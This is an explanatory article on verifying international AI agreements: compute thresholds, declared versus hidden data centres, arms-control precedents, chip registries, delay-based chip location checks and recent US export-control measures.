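# Close monitoring and regularly revised rules in international AI regulation

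## What an international AI agreement would regulate

An international AI agreement is a set of rules on developing or using artificial intelligence that several states accept together, normally with some means of checking one another. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their supporters worry about dangers that cross borders, such as AI help with biological or cyber attacks and the loss of human control over very capable systems, and a state that holds back alone does little about those. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, and they want a halt,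 so their draft treaty sits at the strict end. It is also unusually complete, which makes it a handy specimen.)

Proposed rules range from reporting requirements to outright bans. Among the milder proposals are those of Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation by the United States alone, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) lists incident reports, mandatory tests and a regulator's power to ban a release among his proposals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a stricter rule, an upper limit on the computing used to train a model. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task.

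No binding international limit on AI development appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The Council of Europe's binding AI treaty, open for signature since September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a model anyone may build. It had not taken effect by September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report, only the European Union had deposited one. President Trump said in November that he and President Xi of China had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has announced what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

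### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and no engineer writes any of them by hand. They are set by training, in which a program runs the model on a piece of data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, and does not change the weights.

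Both activities consist mainly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP per second. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the processing work and the hardware that does it. Most of that hardware consists of AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. Since chips differ in speed, proposals often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. A cluster is a group of thousands of chips wired together, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters along with their power supply and cooling.

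Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If an Nvidia H100 chip can manage roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at best, and a real training job gets 40 per cent of that, one chip would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, and 2,000 chips would need about two months. This conversion is rough, since DeepSeek used a different Nvidia chip. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 2,000 chips would cost a little over $60 million, excluding buildings and electricity. DeepSeek-R1 was not an especially large project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the biggest developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

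### Why the proposals count chips

Treaty proposals focus on computing hardware, although compute is only one driver of AI progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the usual list of main drivers: compute, data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns).

An international AI agreement would regulate AI through computing power, or compute, mostly because the other ingredients are so easy to copy. A training method fits in a short document or in somebody's memory. Data and finished weights fit on portable storage devices, and deleting one copy achieves very little if another exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not speak for the UN, gives five technical reasons for working through compute. Frontier training requires it, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months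 for a decade. Large clusters of chips are bulky enough to detect. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips. Inspectors can measure how much compute there is. Finally, few companies have it or can make it, and one firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

Baker and colleagues considered counting electricity instead of AI chips, as large data centres also need a lot of it. But electricity has more uses outside AI than the chips do. Every factory and household uses it, so accounting for all of it would intrude on many people who have nothing to do with AI.

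A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which somebody must report an activity, obtain a licence for it, or stop. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets two. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would make it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 again, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Governments care about what a model can do, though, and a FLOP count measures only how much computation went into training it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if an inspector could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations, whether the limit prevents the harm that led states to negotiate would be a separate question. Better algorithms also achieve the same ability with less compute, so Scher and colleagues would limit large training runs and also restrict some AI research, which is much more intrusive. A limit on training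 also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. For that case, *The Closing Window* (2026) adds monitoring of inference, either to detect forbidden work such as the development of biological weapons or to confirm that chips run only approved models.

Counting chips also leaves out some things that states might well want to regulate. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices with AI in them, especially weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles. The kind of agreement that most of this literature discusses would therefore cover only data centres, and a state could comply with it fully while putting AI in its drones.

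### The parts of an agreement

Besides rules, a working agreement needs a flow of information about what the parties do, a way to judge from it whether they comply, a response when they do not, and an organisation to run all this.

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information. Much of it starts with a declaration, which is a party's own report of its chips, sites or computing work. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power would confirm that notice before giving access. Other monitoring does not depend on honest declarations. Scher and colleagues list intelligence gathering, records of power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

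Verification is the use of that information, and any other evidence, to judge whether a party keeps the rule. For example, a meter in a data centre monitors a cluster by recording how much power it draws each hour. An analyst then does the verification by comparing the readings with the job the operator declared and concluding that the job could not have used so much electricity. A state with excellent monitoring still can't verify compliance if the readings fit a forbidden training run as well as a permitted one.

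Enforcement begins when somebody acts on the finding. Nuclear treaties assign verification and enforcement to different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and those states decide what to do. For AI, Scher and colleagues propose responses that begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a rogue project by other means. Baker and colleagues add that the other parties could also stop complying. All of these responses would harm both sides to some extent, so ideally the threat deters cheating and nobody has to carry it out.

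An international AI agreement needs a believable threat of a response to cheating, as well as affordable ways to detect it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model of two rival countries that can each enter a pause voluntarily and each cheat by advancing in secret. In the model, cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The model is idealised and does not estimate the real costs or gains. But it does show why monitoring, the response to cheating and the benefits of the agreement have to be designed together, since a weaker response or a smaller benefit changes how much monitoring is worth paying for.

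Some technology would both verify compliance and enforce it, such as a chip that blocks unapproved jobs. Finke describes a more ambitious arrangement from earlier literature, in which the signatories jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would be faster than waiting for a Security Council vote, but it would also let each government shut down its rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such tools and suggest, as one safeguard, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

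A treaty that punished only proven violations would reward states for refusing inspections, because inspectors who are kept out cannot find a forbidden training run. The usual remedy, which Baker and colleagues take from nuclear practice, is to treat refusal as a sign of a serious violation. The treaty can also make refusal itself a breach.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a technical body that coordinates the restrictions and the checks on compliance, and an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Other states would join the agreement and might later join the council. The council is kept small so that fewer governments have to agree before it can change a rule. Other countries may object to following rules set by two governments, and the draft relies on both benefits and pressure to get them to join.

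### Declared and undeclared activity

Suppose a state declares ten data centres and says they only run existing models for customers. Its rivals will worry both that the state is using those data centres for something else and that it has another one it did not declare.

Baker and colleagues build their whole account of verification on this split, which they adapted from a framework that the IAEA uses. (Theirs is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not gone through formal peer review.) They divide each worry again, which leaves inspectors with four claims to check:

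- **The declarations are accurate.** A state might say that a cluster was answering customers' questions when it was really training a new model.
- **The declared activity obeys the rules.** A state might report a training run quite honestly and hope that nobody notices the missing approval or the prohibited data.
- **Declared clusters do nothing else.** The declared job may be real and lawful but take up only 60 per cent of the chips' time, with a secret job in the remainder.
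- **No large clusters are missing from the declarations.** A state might hide a whole data centre, put an extra cluster inside a known one, or scatter chips over many small sites.

If all four claims hold, no large violation can have taken place, because any large use of compute is either declared or undeclared and the list covers both. By "large", Baker and colleagues mean work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Much of the checking would use random samples and estimates, so a small violation would fall within the margin of error. Policing small users would also mean inspecting modest clusters and perhaps home computers. Baker and colleagues see the limit to large violations partly as a protection against government overreach, but they acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale use.

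Inspectors can check the first three claims at buildings whose addresses they already have, by installing meters and comparing logs with declarations. To check the fourth, they must search territory where there is nothing to find if the other side is honest. If they find nothing, they can't easily tell whether the country is complying or has hidden its activity well.

A state that wants to cheat will pick the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch a false declaration, an unlawful job or a secret job in a known cluster nine times out of ten, but would find a hidden data centre only two times in ten, the chance of catching a competent cheat is about two in ten, and better meters in the declared buildings will not raise it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge an exception to this rule of thumb. A state could commit one violation in a declared cluster and another in a hidden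 one, each slightly too small to notice, and the two together might amount to a large one. They suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each separate check at half the size that counts as large overall.

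## Why loose monitoring and fixed rules may not be enough

Checking all four claims would be expensive, and it would let foreigners into places that governments prefer to keep closed. States have signed arms treaties that ask for much less. People who think AI needs close monitoring usually rely on three premises:

- A state that holds back while its rivals press on may lose a great deal, so it wants proof that they are holding back too.
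- Forbidden computing uses the same chips as permitted computing and looks much the same from outside.
- A violation may be over quickly, and other states may find it hard to undo.

The case for revising the rules also rests on the premise that the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps changing. These premises hold for only some AI rules.

### Early versions of the argument

The argument is older than the current AI boom. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed a disagreement between writers who wanted regulation to slow AI down and others who thought this hopeless because jurisdictions compete. The pessimists sometimes cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation, and Shulman examined how AI differs from the nuclear case.

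Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared controlling nuclear weapons with preventing an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up enormously. They pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large special equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Checking compliance with an AI treaty would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout the territory of every party. They also noted that states can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, whereas a state that secretly went through an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand the sanctions.

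Shulman and Armstrong did not discuss revising the rules in that summary. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), describes an early proposal for doing so. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) Under a treaty suggested by Wilson, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If they found that there was, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. States' duties would follow the experts' latest judgement, so the treaty would not need to set a fixed limit when it was signed.

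### What a state loses by holding back alone

The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so countries have held leads of several years before. Shulman and Armstrong argued that in an intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough, because the leader would pass through many generations of technology before its rivals began. It might even be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals. A government that believed this would not stop just because its rivals promised to stop too.

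If AI progress stays gradual, the case for close monitoring is much weaker. A rival that cheats for six months would then be roughly six months ahead. That would be unwelcome but probably survivable, so looser monitoring might be enough.

A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, gives up nothing by not building it. It still wants to watch its rivals, because an accident there would harm it too, but rivals who share the belief have little reason to cheat. Monitoring therefore matters most when governments disagree about the danger, and Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk to be the most likely to take the lead.

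Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. Limits on AI development require each state to accept restrictions it would refuse if the others refused them. They argue that such limits need strict verification when one party's cheating threatens the security of the rest. Strict verification is unnecessary for rules that place almost no burden on their parties.

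### When permitted and forbidden work look alike

A satellite can photograph an AI data centre and its cooling equipment, but the picture will look much the same whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. Arms control faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and nuclear missiles. The United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964 with inspectors at both space and missile facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like space-launch pads, and the two governments could agree on limits that each side checked by satellite.

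Early writers on AI regulation were too pessimistic about monitoring computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. Frontier training now requires thousands of chips, so the computers are harder to hide than a reader in 2011 might have expected. But any rule on research would require watching the scientists, which is as intrusive as ever.

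Some of the ambiguity can come from the rule itself. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gives the example of a proposed treaty against producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons. It would cover only material made for weapons after a certain date, so an inspector who found a stock of it would have to establish when it was made and for what purpose. Even very intrusive verification does little good if policymakers can't decide whether an activity is allowed. An agreement against training "dangerous" models would have the same problem. An inspector can apply a FLOP threshold, though it is a crude measure of danger.

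### How quickly a violation could be over

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a verification regime must detect forbidden work early enough for other states to stop it before it significantly alters the balance of power. They propose that negotiators estimate how long detection would take, how long the violator would need to secure its advantage (the breakout time), and whether anyone could disrupt the project in between. Roughly, detection and response together must take less time than breakout.

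A training run can start and finish between inspections. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take about two months on 2,000 H100 chips, so inspectors who visited on one random day a year would have about a one-in-six chance of arriving during it. On 20,000 chips the run would take about six days, assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, and even inspectors who visited on one random day each month would have only a one-in-five chance of arriving during it. These figures matter only if the run leaves no trace. A log that the operator cannot alter would let inspectors detect the run after it ended, which is a good reason to prefer continuous records to visits.

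After finishing a training run, the cheat in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario still has to use the model for further research and turn the results into power to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody knows how long this would take. Occasional inspections and ordinary espionage have a decent chance of catching the cheat if it takes years, but even excellent monitoring may leave no time for a response if it takes weeks.

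### Why a fixed limit drifts

Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds during negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. One reason is that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous. The other is progress in algorithms and data, which they expect will make a model trained at their limit of 10^24 FLOP better, perhaps much better, by the time such an agreement could start.

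Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a lawful training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is about twice the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. The unchanged limit would then permit models that it was written to prevent.

The other numbers in the agreement would become outdated too. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the point where the draft starts to require approval, and almost five years to reach the cap of 10^24. So the exemption looks fairly safe at present. But if better methods forced the parties to lower the cap tenfold, the same 16 chips could reach it in six months, and the parties would have to reconsider the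 exemption.

The draft's restrictions on research, which also cover work that might defeat the verification methods, would slow this drift. If they worked perfectly, a fixed cap might stay useful for a long time, but the list of forbidden topics would then need updating instead.

### What different rules would require

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, lists several practical questions to ask about a verification plan: what somebody must observe, who must reveal it, what other information would be revealed in the process, and whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. The answers vary greatly between rules.

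| Rule | What somebody must observe | How closely | How often the rule would need revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | Whether the other side answers, and whether it reports serious accidents | Hardly at all; news and ordinary intelligence would expose some silences | Rarely, mostly to update what counts as an incident |
| Tests before release | Whether the developer ran the tests, and on the same model that it then released | Access to the model and the test records before each release | Often, perhaps with each generation of models, as old tests become too easy |
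| Compute cap on training | The size of every large training run, and any cluster missing from the declarations | Near-continuous records from every large cluster, plus a search for hidden ones | Regularly, as better methods get more out of the same compute |
| Ban on some AI research | What researchers are working on, including small experiments | Very closely, through interviews, whistleblowers and perhaps laboratory records | Often, since new methods may fall outside the old definitions |
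| Full shutdown of AI chips | Whether known chips draw power, and whether others are running elsewhere | Lightly at a known site, plus a wide search for hidden ones | Rarely, mainly to update which chips count |

The entries on revision are rough judgements, because no such treaty has been in force long enough to provide data. They suggest that strictness, monitoring and revision don't increase together. A shutdown is the strictest of these rules, but its text could stay the same for years. Tests before release are mild and don't require constant monitoring of chips, but somebody has to keep writing new ones. These tests also miss any model that a company uses internally and never releases.

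### Permitted use and intrusion

Suppose a known data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which together draw about 7 megawatts at full load, or about 700 watts each. If the agreement requires a complete shutdown, an inspector can meter the power supply and look for a reading near zero. A reading of several megawatts means a violation, and the inspector doesn't need to know anything about the software.

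If the operator is allowed to run existing models for customers, the power meter will read several megawatts on a lawful day and could read about the same during a secret training run. The inspector therefore has to find out what kind of work the chips are doing. If the agreement also permits small training runs, the inspector needs to know the size of each run and which weights it started from. Otherwise an operator could carry out 100 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, each continuing from the last, and end up with a model trained with nearly 10^24 FLOP without asking for approval.

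So a rule that permits more use of the chips needs more detailed monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept this, and propose that inspectors at first have continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant functions on the chips to tell inference from training. Scher and colleagues expect this finer control to allow more safe use with fewer inspections. Fewer foreigners would then enter the building, but the monitoring would collect much more detailed information about what happens there.

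*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on emerging technology and arms control, points out that the information a state reveals to prove its compliance can also help its adversary, so technology that improves monitoring doesn't always make an agreement easier to reach. A government with a lot to hide might therefore prefer a blunt rule that forbids more but requires it to reveal less. But Shulman and Armstrong warned that even incremental advances in AI offer enormous economic and humanitarian gains, and that giving them up because of a distant and uncertain danger would be very hard politically. The shutdown is easy to check at a known site, but it is probably the hardest of the five rules to get any government to sign.

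States may also be unwilling to pay for close monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds plausible similarities between verifying nuclear and AI treaties, but judges that governments would accept less costly verification for AI because they gave AI security a fairly low priority. It says this could change as the risks become more pressing.

### Agreements with little or no inspection

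Modest commitments can work without close monitoring or regular revision. Two governments that both fear an accident have a reason to answer a hotline even if neither can inspect the other. Conversely, War on the Rocks argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a total ban on military AI as unworkable but suggests that states could prohibit some applications if the rules are clear and the parties can verify compliance.

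National intelligence agencies may be able to verify compliance on their own if violations are visible from outside. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which forbids putting nuclear weapons in space, where any country can look for them. (The 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground also relied on detection from a distance.) They add that few people at the time thought weapons in space would be militarily effective, so countries gave up little by agreeing to the treaty. Intelligence agencies might well notice a new AI data centre, but they would find it harder to learn what it computes.

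Emery-Xu and colleagues think a non-proliferation agreement might be a more realistic basis for AI governance than limits on everybody. A few leading powers would keep the technology, accept some norms for its use and stop it from spreading, while other countries would receive some of its benefits. Tracking goods that cross borders is less invasive than tracking how people use them inside a country. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. This is a strong argument if the main danger is AI spreading too widely. But if the danger comes from the leading powers' own development, and they always gain by taking one more risk, a non-proliferation agreement would let the most dangerous projects continue.

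The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best-known example of a broad ban without inspectors. Major powers promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention has no formal verification provisions. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the signatories did not believe verification was possible, and they signed anyway because a violation would not have been a critical threat to their security. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons, which were a better deterrent. The Soviet Union and others flagrantly violated the convention.

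The Soviet violation is good evidence that signing a treaty does not stop a government that wants to cheat. It is weaker evidence that inspections would have stopped the cheating, because nobody tried them and a biological laboratory is much easier to hide than thousands of AI chips. The convention may still have kept some other states from developing biological weapons. The reasons governments signed are more relevant to AI. They accepted an unverified ban on a weapon they could do without, and they are unlikely to see frontier AI that way if they expect it to decide who is strongest. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case, with or without verification, of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

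### An international monopoly

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy, concluded that a system relying on inspection and "similar police-like methods" offered no prospect of security. Besides giving technical reasons, it argued that proposals for inspection had ignored how national rivalry would undermine them. It recommended an international monopoly on the dangerous work instead. Governments never carried out the plan.

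Emery-Xu and colleagues want people to reconsider the idea for AI. A single organisation would control the most advanced systems and deter others from building their own. They argue that this would need less invasive monitoring than limits on many separate developers. Presumably this is because inspectors would not have to judge whether each national project stays within its permitted size, since any large frontier project outside the organisation would be a violation. Inspectors would still need to find hidden projects and distinguish frontier projects from the ordinary AI work that the rest of the world would presumably want to continue.

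Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the monopoly could erode national sovereignty, and powerful states tend to fear that a rival will capture such an institution. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it too early to say whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation agreement or verified limits would be the most feasible. A monopoly would also need rules that change. Somebody has to define which work is reserved for the organisation, and if better algorithms let a small company do work that once required a frontier cluster, the old definition will not cover that company.

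## Tracking AI chips and finding unreported data centres

A compute cap, a non-proliferation agreement and an international monopoly would all require knowing where the AI chips are. Most AI data centres use chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the enforcement of such agreements into three problems: ensuring that every new chip ends up in a monitored data centre, finding existing chips and bringing them under monitoring, and keeping monitored chips within the rules. The third depends largely on devices that monitor what the chips compute.

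Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, under these three problems. They list 15 kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips within the rules, 11 for controlling new chips and only 8 for finding hidden ones. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections inside chip factories, and only two include a way to detect illegal trade in chips.

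### How an AI chip is made

Most AI chips are designed by companies, such as Nvidia, that do not make their own chips. A chip factory, or fab, prints the design onto silicon wafers. Fabs make the most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw tiny circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

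The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor in use. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates the packaging method used for frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale.

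A registry of new AI chips could start from the records of five companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would currently be enough to keep new chips out of unmonitored sites. If it failed, the parties could stop production altogether, because so few plants make the chips. That would be a drastic fallback, and no similar one exists for chips that companies have already sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work, a secret fab would become more feasible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes also tracking critical manufacturing equipment and components, which would make it harder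 to equip such a fab unnoticed.

### What a registry would record

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry in which chipmakers and fabs report how many high-performance chips they make, the chips' specifications and who buys them. They would add a chain of custody, a continuous record of who holds each chip after manufacture, where it moves and its owner's declared use for it.

The basic record at a fab is its production count. A fab could under-report, so inspectors would want to compare its figures with those of its suppliers and customers. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of memory. If memory makers have sold 6 million stacks for AI chips and packaging plants report 900,000 finished chips, then 600,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. The cause might be innocent, such as breakage or a stockpile, but inspectors would have to investigate.

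The fab also needs to know whose chips it is making, since a front company could order chips for a buyer who isn't allowed to have them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, has already set out required checks for fabs and packaging companies in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under these rules, BIS presumes that certain advanced processors fall under its AI chip controls unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that transfers of certain advanced chips now need a licence anywhere in the world unless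 BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Even designers in Israel can't qualify as "authorised", so they need individual approval.

Packaging is a sensible point to give each chip a serial number, because that is when it becomes a finished unit. A registry that recorded only totals would be too coarse. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so a 1 per cent error would be about 200,000 chips, enough for a very large cluster. Serial numbers let an inspector ask to see a particular chip.

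When a chip is sold, the registry needs a transfer report with the serial number, the old and new owners and the destination. Requiring both seller and buyer to file one helps, because a report without its counterpart then stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even if the agreement has to cover smaller clusters. They acknowledge that diverting enough chips, for example in transit, becomes easier if a cheat needs only a few.

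*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips after installation and set up security cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately if the host agreed to let inspectors in. Inspectors would not need to read every serial number. If 5 per cent of a site's chips were missing, a random check of 60 serial numbers would find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. If only 0.5 per cent were missing, the same check would miss the loss about three times in four, so detecting small thefts would require a much larger sample or cameras.

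Resale needs another transfer report. Disposal needs particular care because an owner could report a chip as scrapped and then sell it, and the sale would go unnoticed if the registry entry had simply been deleted. If owners wrote off 5 per cent of 20 million chips each year, a million chips would leave the registry annually. It would be safer to keep each entry open until an inspector or a trusted recycler had confirmed that the chip was destroyed.

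The parties would also need to trust each other's entries in the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten assume the tracking works as designed and don't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing it at home.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors can't be in every data centre all the time, so several proposals would verify chips' locations remotely. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond.

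The chip holds a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages in a way others can check. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a correctly signed answer from a chip 5 milliseconds after sending it a request. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away. The practical limit is closer to 500 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre are about a third slower than light in empty space. China is much farther from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Repeating the test from other servers narrows the area further.

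A slow answer proves much less. An answer after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, a range that takes in most of China, and the chip could even be next door to the server on a congested network. The method therefore needs trusted servers close to the chips. Even then it gives only a general area, since chips in southern Malaysia and Singapore could answer in nearly the same time. Scher and Thiergart consider this imprecision an advantage because a state can show that its chips are where they should be without revealing the exact site.

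The method fails if somebody extracts the private key, because another device can then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and think remote location checks probably need chips with better protection against tampering. Older chips could use a secondary processor installed beside them, but it would also have to be secure. A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, switched off or in a different place, so somebody has to inspect it in person.

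The location check also doesn't show what a chip computes, or for whom. Even if a chip stays where its seller sent it, a company barred from buying it could be using it all the time.

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The main American bill on tracking chips is the Chip Security Act. When its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, they said the necessary technology existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

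Nvidia was apparently less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said to him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Three security companies have written to Congress in support of the bill, but they develop location technology and would profit if it passed. Nobody in this dispute is neutral, and a public test of the technology against determined tampering would be better evidence than these statements.

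The bill may not lead to signal-based tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, one that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. But the definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and the department chooses which method to require. Newsroom America lists company attestations, which amount to declarations, as another option, so the department's choice matters a great deal.

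Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, makes a good practical objection to the word "periodic". If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can return the missing chips in time or hide others, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice.

The bill is close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to put all three in the final package. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

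There is some evidence that smuggling happens on a large scale. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article relays NBC. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16. This is only a rough indication of scale, since the charges are unproven and the shipments may have contained other equipment. Sputnik also mentions earlier cases in which companies bought American AI chips that then went on to China, a transfer that a registry covering only the first sale would not have recorded.

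### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't import advanced chips may be able to rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but Chinese companies had little need to smuggle them because they could apparently rent time on chips in those countries legally.

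The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to American AI technology in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its press release, gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with it, so it covers ordinary AI chips rather than superintelligence in the usual sense.

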